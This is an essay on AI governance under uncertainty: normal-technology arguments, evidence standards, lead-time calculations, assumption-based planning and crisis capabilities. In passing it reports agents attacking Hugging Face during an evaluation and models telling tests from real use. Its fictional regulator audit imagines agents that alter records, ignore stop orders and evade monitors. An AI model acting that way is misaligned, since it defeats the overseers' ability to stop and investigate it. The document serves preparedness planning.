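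Nordmann is right about the slip, and Roache is right that a low probability doesn't settle what to do. Nordmann's discussion of climate change suggests how to combine these points. He did not object to saying that the Netherlands would be under water within decades if warming continued, because that statement leads people to ask whether the trend will continue and whether they can stop it. Planners can treat AI forecasts the same way. An if-then commitment also avoids the slip, since the company adopts the costly safeguard only if the condition is met.

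Nordmann's examples of the slip included the claim that lawmakers must adjust criminal codes because machines would act more and more independently. Machines now act independently, and California is suing OpenAI over what its agents did. That doesn't make the 2007 advice bad, because a criminal code written then for such machines would probably have fitted them poorly, and lawmakers could wait many years. The same advice is riskier when lawmakers have two years.

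### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most influential recent argument for planning from present evidence. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but took decades to do it.

The argument depends on distinguishing AI's capabilities from how people use them. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals adopt the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two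 decades because engineers couldn't let them learn by crashing millions of times.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society will usually have time to adapt, even if models improve very fast. They expect most benefits and risks to come from using AI, so they would put most safeguards where it is used. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work without that information.

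They call this approach *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so that a shock does less damage. They group the policies into four kinds:

- protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building capacity, for example through technical expertise in government and research on risks
- preparing for specific trouble with early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
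- spreading power more widely, for example through openly released models and several competing regulators

They think the first three would help whatever happens to AI. They concede that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend it cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

They oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on downloadable models. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and that relying on a few companies creates a single point of failure. They also distrust cost-benefit calculations for catastrophic AI risks, because there is no record of similar events to base the probabilities on. They prefer policies that do little harm if their assumptions are wrong.

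### How well the view has held up

Labor market evidence, such as the continued demand for radiologists, fits their account fairly well. But jobs for young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have fallen, so some effects may come sooner.

One of their testable predictions looks weaker. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on a mix of questions. The professionals had been far ahead a year earlier. A tie doesn't refute the prediction, but few planners would now expect people to keep up with AI at forecasting.

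The Hugging Face break-in is harder to fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's account. They argued that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in an evaluation, and no customer had adopted them. Supporters can fairly reply that the essay recommends the remedy, which is to give a system access only to what it needs. Even so, the harm came before the slow stages of adoption that were supposed to provide time.

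*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI spreads slowly but objects that a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one. This matters less to a planner than it seems to, because small steps can deal with a harm that arrives slowly enough to correct, whether or not it has a precedent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to write concrete scenarios. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they tell people who want a picture of 2027 that it will look much like 2025. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A plan based entirely on their view therefore has no obvious fallback.

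### Revisions in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan narrowed their claims during 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of the economy but not their account of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) argued that the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons made AI abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

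They reply that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. Whether misuse is manageable depends on who gains more from AI, attackers or defenders, and on how well society has prepared. They point out that for years programs have found software flaws faster than people can, and that defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. They admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the transition won't be smooth by default.

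They estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting access would cause only a few months' delay. Toner takes very rapid progress seriously but reaches a similar conclusion in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She thinks strict nonproliferation would be ineffective and damaging to freedom. A few months' delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix known weaknesses.

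The weakest part of the case for resilience is that governments have funded so little of it. Kapoor and Narayanan describe American policy so far as underwhelming and blame the government's difficulty with ordinary lawmaking. A planner who drops a restriction, relying instead on screening and early warning, therefore has to check that someone has funded both.

The other revision concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better. In 2025 they barely discussed it, because they thought improved models would still run into obstacles in the outside world. In July 2026, Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still did not expect any single laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work.

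By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had made it a research priority. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) announced their new research organisation, STABL, which will measure progress towards it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will still limit how fast AI transforms society. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. The disagreement is partly about evidence, since Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which will give both sides useful evidence.

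### Acting too early and acting too late

The strongest objection to small steps is that the evidence may arrive too late to use. David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. Once the effects are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, a British Royal Commission thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they raised from unsurfaced roads. By the time people understood traffic, smog and sprawl, they had built cities around the car.

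Collingridge wanted governments to favour choices whose mistakes would show up quickly and be easy to correct, rather than try to forecast better. This is close to Lindblom's advice, but officials also have to keep later steps possible, for instance by making sure that a hospital can switch off an AI system and still treat patients.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

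Collingridge worried mainly about technology becoming hard to change, while Bengio and colleagues also warn that rules can become hard to change. The EU's experience with the AI Act supports the worry about rules, since business groups treated the Commission's first draft as the default and resisted changes to it. An early rule is much less risky if it expires or comes up for review on a fixed date.

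### How much evidence should a rule need?

In 2025 two groups of academics disagreed about how to handle this dilemma. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* in response to growing calls for AI rules to meet a high standard of evidence. They value evidence but think it is lopsided, because familiar, measurable harms are easier to study and companies control much of the relevant data. They argue that a high standard therefore leads governments to neglect unfamiliar risks, even serious ones. They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

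They concluded that the first rules should produce evidence. They listed 15 goals for such rules, including model registration, incident reporting, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection. Governments don't need proof of a specific danger to justify asking companies what they know.

Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the California report, and 19 colleagues defended evidence-based policy in *Science* that summer. They reasoned that rules based on a poor understanding of AI can miss the real risks and impose costs without any benefit. They wanted governments to decide what counts as credible evidence and to encourage testing before release, monitoring after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. They agreed that incomplete evidence should not be an excuse for inaction.

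The two groups thus wanted many of the same first steps. They differ more in emphasis, over what a government should do about a severe harm that has never happened when research may not settle the question in time. Supporters of a high standard of evidence can argue that mistaken restrictions also do damage, and that the people harmed by them deserve a justification. Their critics can reply that waiting is also a decision, and that it usually benefits the companies holding the missing data. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all later worked on the 2026 safety report, which describes the dilemma without recommending specific policies.

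The amount of evidence needed for a rule should depend on how burdensome the rule is and how easily a government can reverse it. An official needs little evidence to require incident reports, which are informative and impose little burden, but much more to ban a class of models. Neither group's argument, however, establishes how long an official can safely keep gathering evidence.

### When small steps are fast enough

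Small steps can work only if the lead time, from the first sign of a risk to a working safeguard, is shorter than the time until AI reaches a dangerous level. If the danger begins at *K* times today's time horizon, and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the time remaining is

*T* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub> *K*

Suppose a task becomes dangerous to automate once AI systems reach 16 times today's time horizon, which is four doublings away. That leaves 28 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months, but only 16 if it doubles every four. A rule that takes 24 months to put in place would be four months early in the first case and eight months late in the second.

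Measured progress is closer to the faster case. In January 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months for models released since 2023. At that pace, about 17 months remain and the rule arrives nearly seven months late. Officials also won't know exactly where the danger begins, so they should try several values:

| Doubling time | Danger at 8 times today's horizon | Danger at 16 times | Danger at 32 times |
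|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 months late | 4 months early | 11 months early |
| 4.3 months | 11 months late | 7 months late | 2.5 months late |
| 4 months | 12 months late | 8 months late | 4 months late |

An official can also do the calculation in reverse. A 24-month rule is in time for four doublings only if each takes at least six months. The official then needs only to judge whether the doubling time is above or below six months, not forecast it precisely.

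At a doubling time of 4.3 months, AI's time horizon grows about 48-fold in 24 months, so the official would have to start work when it was one forty-eighth of the dangerous level. Few legislatures would act on a danger that distant. Even 24 months is quick for a major law. The EU took four years to get from the first public warnings about general-purpose AI to the first legal duties.

Shortening the lead time is often easier than persuading people to act earlier. Suppose 15 of the 24 months go on drafting, consultation and building software. If a ministry does that work now and leaves only the final decision and rollout, its remaining lead time is nine months. It could then wait eight months for better evidence and still finish in time, even at the 4.3-month pace. The health ministry in the scenario example would gain the same advantage by preparing DNA screening now and switching it on later.

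Reviews also have to keep pace. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies set if-then triggers in advance and review their rules every three or six months. Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole, but the intervals look reasonable. If the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, it grows about 2.6-fold between half-yearly reviews and about sevenfold between annual ones.

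The calculation assumes steady growth, but a new method can bring a sudden jump. It also estimates only when AI becomes capable of harm. If the harm requires companies to reorganise their work, as mass job losses would, officials can add the time this takes, perhaps several years. For misuse by a small group, the extra time may be only the few months before openly available models catch up.

### Harm that people can see and undo

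Even a correction with a short lead time can't begin until someone detects the problem, and some problems are much easier to detect than others. Investigators can usually find the cause of a plane crash, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, and regulators have been slow to act. Dangerous capabilities may also go undetected because models can often distinguish tests from real use, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common.

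Planning by small steps also requires that the harm be reversible, or at least small enough to bear while people learn from it. A bank can refund a customer who fell for a cloned voice, and a city can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or undo an epidemic. With harms like these, planners may not have clear evidence until the disaster happens.

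Job losses mostly meet the conditions for planning by small steps. They take time, they appear in payroll records, and governments can compensate people, though support for displaced workers takes years to build. Voice-cloning scams also meet the conditions, because victims complain and most losses are limited. An AI-assisted biological attack meets almost none of them, since it may come soon after the capability appears, give no visible warning and cause irreversible harm.

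It is harder to tell whether small steps would work for automated AI research. The company doing the research can see the acceleration first, while outsiders may learn about it months later. Small steps might therefore work for the company and fail for a government that relies on published results. Requiring companies to report on models used only by their own staff would shorten that delay, and it would impose little enough burden to adopt before anyone knows how fast automation will proceed.

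### Small steps compared with scenario planning

| | Small steps | Scenario planning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low at each step, but a late correction can be very expensive | Higher at the start, including preparations for futures that may never come |
| Accountability | People can check each step against its results | People can check the decisions, but it is hard to say whether a scenario was good |
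| Speed | Quick to start, slow to make a large change | Slow to start, quick to respond if the preparations are in place |
| Typical failure | The safeguard arrives after the harm | Managers ignore the scenarios or prepare for a vivid but wrong future |

Small steps are cheaper for most policies because officials spend money only on problems that have appeared. This advantage disappears when delay is costly, as it was for the health ministry in the rapid-progress scenario.

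In ordinary cases, small steps also make it easier to hold officials accountable. Voters can see the scam, the new rule and whether the number of scams fell. A ministry that spends money preparing for a scenario that hasn't happened has fewer results to show them. But if each official makes a reasonable small change and the changes together are inadequate, nobody is clearly responsible. A written lead-time estimate would help, because a reviewer could later ask who knew that the rule would be late.

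Scenario planning saves time only when it leads to preparations. Shell's planners anticipated the oil shock, but at first most of the company didn't act on their work. A ministry that wrote excellent scenarios but drafted no law would respond no faster than one that had waited.

Small steps can lead to anchoring, as scenarios can. Officials start from the current policy each time, so a series of sensible adjustments can stay close to an outdated baseline. They can limit the damage from both kinds of anchoring by using small steps for harms that are slow, visible and reversible, and scenarios for the few that aren't. For those few, they should pay now for whatever takes longest to build.

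## Checking a plan for hidden assumptions about capabilities

Officials can't decide what to build early until they know what their plan assumes, and few plans list their assumptions. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed a method for finding them while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into a likely future, which became much harder to defend when the Soviet empire collapsed and even short-term trends stopped being a good guide. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) start from an existing plan instead of a forecast and look for the beliefs about the future that the plan depends on.

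### Assumption-Based Planning

The method has five steps:

1. Find the plan's important assumptions.
2. Find those that could fail within the plan's lifetime.
3. Choose signposts that would show them failing.
4. Choose *shaping actions*, which make failure less likely.
5. Choose *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case an assumption fails anyway.

An assumption is important if planners would have to change the plan significantly were it false. The Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would work was important. It also assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, but this mattered less because it would operate in much the same way alone. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind a draft of the Army's doctrine, eight of them unstated. In the sample of nine that they published, only the unstated ones were arguably important. In a 2002 book also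 called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar called assumptions that hold up a plan "load-bearing".

The best place to look for a plan's unstated assumptions is in its choices. An army that stresses attack over defence must expect conditions that favour attack. A promise to train excellent soldiers reveals no such expectation, because no army would choose to train bad ones. Likewise, an auditor learns little from an AI plan's promise of "strong oversight". But if the plan funds text filters and not the monitoring of AI agents, its authors probably expect harm to come from what models write.

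The method needs a plan that reflects hard choices. RAND tried it on an Army list of desirable equipment, drawn up without regard to cost, and learned little because the list included almost everything. A national AI strategy without a budget would be just as hard to audit.

To find out which assumptions could fail, planners ask what could happen, which includes much more than what they expect to happen. Dewar and colleagues warn that people, including technologists, often underestimate how quickly things can change. An assumption can also fail in several ways. For example, the Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because an enemy overran Europe or because European governments asked the Americans to leave. It actually failed because the threat disappeared, which few planners would have thought the most plausible reason.

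To stop experts from extending current trends, RAND asked them to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and having to say what the Army should look like. Before answering, they could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. Each question revealed a change that the expert considered both possible and important. AI planners could run the same exercise with a three-year sleep. A planner who asks "Do AI agents hire people?" has named a possibility that the plan may not cover. The exercise looks promising as a remedy for anchoring because it removes the present as a starting point. However, only 16 people took part, all of them at RAND, and nobody compared the exercise with another method.

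Royal Dutch/Shell's plans for a North Atlantic gas field are an example of hedging. The company was considering a platform that would cost billions of dollars and pay off only if gas prices stayed high. Its planners saw that prices could fall if the Soviet Union opened up and sold more gas to Europe. Shell cut the cost of the platform and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices did fall, Shell could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier. This account comes from Peter Schwartz, who had worked on Shell's scenarios, so it may be biased in the planners' favor.

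Planners can apply the lead-time test to each action to decide whether it can wait. It can if a signpost will give enough warning to finish the work, or if planners can act quickly enough once the assumption has failed.

There is little evidence that the whole method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing done in the short term could prove that it does, and they judge the method by whether planners find it useful.

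### A worked example: the regulator's incident plan

In this fictional example, a national regulator wrote a plan in January 2026 for incidents involving AI agents, to be used until the end of 2028. A company must check an agent's work when each task ends and report any serious incident within a day. The regulator then has another day to respond. Officials have told ministers that they will respond within three days of the start of any incident. An auditor reads the plan in December 2026.

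The officials can keep their promise only if every task ends within a day, but the text doesn't mention how long agents work without supervision. Suppose a task lasts ten days and the agent starts deleting records in the first hour. The company may not notice until day 10. It would then report the incident on day 11, and the regulator would respond on day 12.

This assumption could easily fail before the end of 2028. Even if the length of unsupervised work doubled once a year, one day would become eight in three years. METR's time horizon has been doubling much faster, but the auditor shouldn't simply apply that rate, because it measures how long tasks take people, not how long agents run alone.

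The assumption could also fail even if models don't improve. Customers might leave existing agents running over a long weekend, or one agent might pass unfinished work to another, so that each runs for a few hours but nobody checks the work for weeks. A signpost such as "an agent runs for more than 24 hours" would not detect the second case. A better measure is the number of hours since a person last checked the work, which companies would also find harder to disguise by splitting one task into several.

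The auditor finds four other important assumptions:

| Assumption | Latest evidence | What breaks if it fails | Signpost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents work unsupervised for at most a day | January 2026 | The regulator responds after a week or more instead of three days | In one quarter, 5% of incident reports involve work that nobody had checked for over 24 hours | Draft a power to demand records while a task is still running |
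| An incident involves one agent | January 2026 | Stopping that agent leaves others at work | Several agents cooperate in an attack | Choose one official to lead, with a contact list for all large developers |
| The company can stop its agent on request | September 2025 | An order to stop has no effect | An agent keeps running after a stop order in a drill | Agree with cloud providers on how to cut off computing power |
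| An agent's records show what it did | November 2025 | Investigators can't find the cause | Investigators find missing or altered records in two incidents | Have customers keep a separate copy |
| Staff must check every incident summary that an agent writes | June 2025 | Staff waste time on checks that find almost nothing | For two quarters, agents' summaries contain fewer errors than those by staff | Check a random sample, and end the full check in December 2027 unless officials renew it |

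One signpost had appeared before the audit. About 700 agents joined the attack in the real break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, so the regulator should stop assuming that an incident involves one agent. The assumption about summaries guards against over-preparation, because if it failed, the plan would have become too strict.

A shaping action could keep the one-day assumption true where a mistake would do the most damage. For example, the regulator could require agents with access to payments or hospital systems to pause once a day until a person has checked their work. If the rule takes 12 months to write and the signpost is likely to give six months' warning, officials should start drafting now. The contact list takes two weeks, so it could wait, but it is so little work that there is no reason to delay it.

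Hedging can undermine shaping. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where standing firm may deter an attack but backing away to get a head start may invite one. If the regulator announces detailed preparations for agents that run unchecked for weeks, companies may conclude that it has accepted such agents.

The five assumptions could fail alone or together, in 31 possible combinations (2<sup>5</sup> − 1). Dewar and colleagues recommend testing assumptions one at a time unless a particular combination clearly matters. In AI, a combination often will matter, because a single new model could work for longer, coordinate with copies of itself and evade its monitors. The auditor should therefore also test the case in which many agents work unchecked for days, their records are unreliable and the company can't stop them. Hedges that look adequate individually may still fail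 in this case if they all depend on the same four people.

### How likely does a risk have to be?

An audit produces a list of possible failures, and officials may be tempted to pay for a hedge against each one. A simple calculation shows which are worth the money. If preparation costs *C* and would avert a share *e* of a loss *L*, it pays on average when the probability of the loss, *p*, satisfies

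*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

Preparation that costs 10 and fully averts a loss of 200 is worthwhile if the risk of that loss exceeds 5%. If it averts only half the loss, the risk has to exceed 10%. These thresholds apply to the total risk over the period in which the preparation works. A risk of 2% a year comes to about 9.6% over five years, which is enough to justify preparation that averts the whole loss but slightly too low to justify preparation that averts half.

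This calculation may let people agree on the decision even when they disagree about the risk. An official who believes the risk is 8% and one who believes it is 30% should both buy the complete safeguard. But they also have to estimate how well the safeguard would work, and people who have spent months designing one will probably be too optimistic. The cost should include the burden on companies and users as well as the regulator's budget. Officials may reasonably pay more than the average would justify to prevent a loss that a country couldn't recover from.

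Staged spending can make preparation worthwhile even when the risk is lower. Suppose the risk is 4%, so that spending all 10 now would save only 8 on average. The regulator could instead spend 2 now on design and legal drafting, and the other 8 only if a signpost appears. If the signpost has a 12% chance of appearing, including false alarms, the average cost falls to 2 + 0.12 × 8 = 2.96. The average saving is still 8 if the signpost always appears in time. Staging costs more than it saves if the signpost appears in time in fewer than 37% of the cases where the harm occurs (2.96 / 8).

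Expiry dates limit the burden of precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. If the strictest recombinant DNA rules had included an expiry date, someone would have had to justify renewing them or let them lapse once the case for them weakened. But a useful safeguard can lapse because a legislature is busy or an industry lobbies against renewal. Where the harm would be irreversible, lawmakers can instead set a review date and keep the measure in force until someone decides to end it.

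Preparations are easier to justify if they work in several futures. Suppose a safeguard that costs 10 would fully avert a loss of 200 from a runaway agent, which has a 3% chance of happening. The expected saving is only 6, less than the safeguard costs. If it would also avert an equal loss from a stolen model, with another 3% chance, the expected saving rises to about 12 and the safeguard is worth buying. An incident desk with staff on duty at night might help in both cases, but software that recognises text from one particular model probably wouldn't.

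### Testing a plan by computer

Robust Decision Making uses computers to test plans in many futures. Like Assumption-Based Planning, which it builds on, it came from RAND. As Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, the people responsible first agree on their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then run a model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions and look for the conditions that separate futures where the plan works from those where it fails. They then compare ways to repair the plan, and repeat the process if necessary.

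A water agency in Southern California used the method on a 25-year plan that had ignored climate change. In about 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20% more than expected. The plan did badly only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain reached the groundwater, and climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected.

The agency could cut the number of expensive futures from 120 to about 30 just by comparing supply with demand every five years and correcting the plan when the gap grew too large. Recycling and storing more water early on reduced the number to 25, so most of the improvement came from monitoring and correcting the plan. However, managers in the simulation always notice the gap and act on it, and real managers may not.

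In RAND's other example, an official forecast depended on one assumption. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew federal support for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues tried every level of compensation from 0 to 100% and found that renewal would save taxpayers money at almost any level above zero.

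The method is harder to apply to AI because water agencies have good models of rainfall and demand, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI agents cause accidents. Running a poor model a thousand times could lead people to mistake guesses for measurements.

### A pilot of capability-based planning

People can rate options by judgment when there is no good model. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) reports a small pilot that tested a way to do this. In the paper, a "capability" is something a government can do in a crisis, such as cutting off an AI system's computing power.

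They began by collecting fewer than 30 scenarios about four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each threat, they chose three axes with two values each and looked for scenarios for every combination. For cyberattacks, the axes were whether somebody intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the AI, and whether a person approved the decisive action.

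The axes are meant to keep planners from collecting only the scenarios they already worry about. Twelve of the 15 scenarios used to draw up an American list of emergency capabilities in the 2000s involved terrorism, which skewed the list. Choosing axes doesn't remove such bias, but others can see which axes the planners chose and dispute them.

The team then rated government capabilities in each scenario. They asked whether a capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. They identified 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice.

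From these ratings, Mengesha and colleagues worked out what a government should prioritise under five decision rules. One rule favoured capabilities that helped without severe side effects, while another counted only those that were irreplaceable in the worst scenarios. Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked at or near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share.

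If this pattern holds up, governments could start coordinating before they agree on how much risk to accept. The suggested first steps are inexpensive, such as deciding which institution will lead in each type of crisis and checking whether officials already have working contacts with AI companies and allies. Governments may need more preparation than these steps provide. In the raters' judgment, a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities in most cases, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once.

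Mengesha and colleagues hold the ranking "lightly" and say that their assessments aren't representative. The ratings reflect the raters' prior beliefs, particularly about actions that no government has taken. A different team would have chosen different scenarios, and because every scenario counts equally, that choice is a hidden weighting. The scenarios also fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress. The ratings show what governments would need, but not what any particular government already has or when to invest.

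The ranking can also encourage over-preparation. Nearly every scenario in the set is a crisis, so a capability can score well even if crises are very rare. The scale for side effects also puts purely financial costs in its lowest category. A high rank is therefore a reason to do the break-even calculation, but can't replace it.

### Britain's influenza plan

Mengesha and colleagues use Britain's preparations before COVID-19 as an example of the danger of planning for one scenario. Pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't account for people spreading a disease without symptoms.

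*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), from Britain's public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, faults the government for relying on two worst-case scenarios for new infectious diseases. In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic killed 820,000 people, while any other new disease killed 200. Officials had based the smaller figure on the outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus, in 2002 and 2003. They had also planned to cope with mass illness from influenza rather than to stop it from spreading.

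An audit could have identified both assumptions. The assumption that a new disease other than influenza would stay small depended heavily on one outbreak more than 15 years earlier. If that assumption was wrong, the country would need to test people, trace their contacts and isolate them on a huge scale, but had no system that could grow quickly enough. Officials might have hedged by designing such a system and keeping a small part of it running.

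This was harder than it looks in hindsight, because experts across the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest threat. Hallett agrees that it still is, but she concludes that SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Officials therefore shouldn't have ruled out anything like COVID-19, even though they couldn't be expected to predict COVID-19 itself.

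Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the inquiry that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than she had. Her objection is reasonable, because a full plan for every disease would be wasteful. It applies less to an audit of the one existing plan, since planners could have started by asking what would happen if that plan's main assumption were wrong.

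In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering advised the government not to let likelihood drive its priorities, because likelihood is so hard to estimate. Hallett agrees that it should count for less. But planners who ignore likelihood have no basis for refusing an expensive precaution against a remote danger. The break-even calculation is a compromise, because planners only have to judge whether the likelihood is above or below a certain level.

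### Signs that an audit has failed

The clearest sign of a weak audit is that nothing in the plan changed. The auditors may have listed only assumptions that are unlikely to be wrong, such as that AI will remain important, or avoided those that senior officials had publicly defended. An audit is also suspicious if every assumption it found would fail in the same direction. If it finds only ways AI could be more dangerous than the plan assumes, the revised plan will tend to be too strict.

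A plan may rely on a hedge that doesn't exist or has never been properly tested. From 2008 to 2019, British risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan, never received one and isn't satisfied that it existed. The country did have an influenza strategy from 2011, but according to the inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, the government had never properly tested it and abandoned it when the pandemic came. An auditor should ask to see each hedge and find out when people last practised using it.

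Each signpost needs a named person to watch it, a date for the next check and somebody who has to respond to what the check finds. The planners may not be the right people to watch it. In the fictional example, the staff who receive incident reports would see periods of unsupervised work getting longer well before the officials who wrote the plan. If the table still gives January 2026 as the date of the latest evidence in January 2028, probably nobody has checked for anything newer.

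The hardest sign to interpret is a trigger that planners move or drop when a model may have reached it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Such a change can be justified, because a trigger may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Outsiders can more easily judge whether it was justified if planners decide in advance who may change a trigger and keep reporting results against the old one for about a year afterward.
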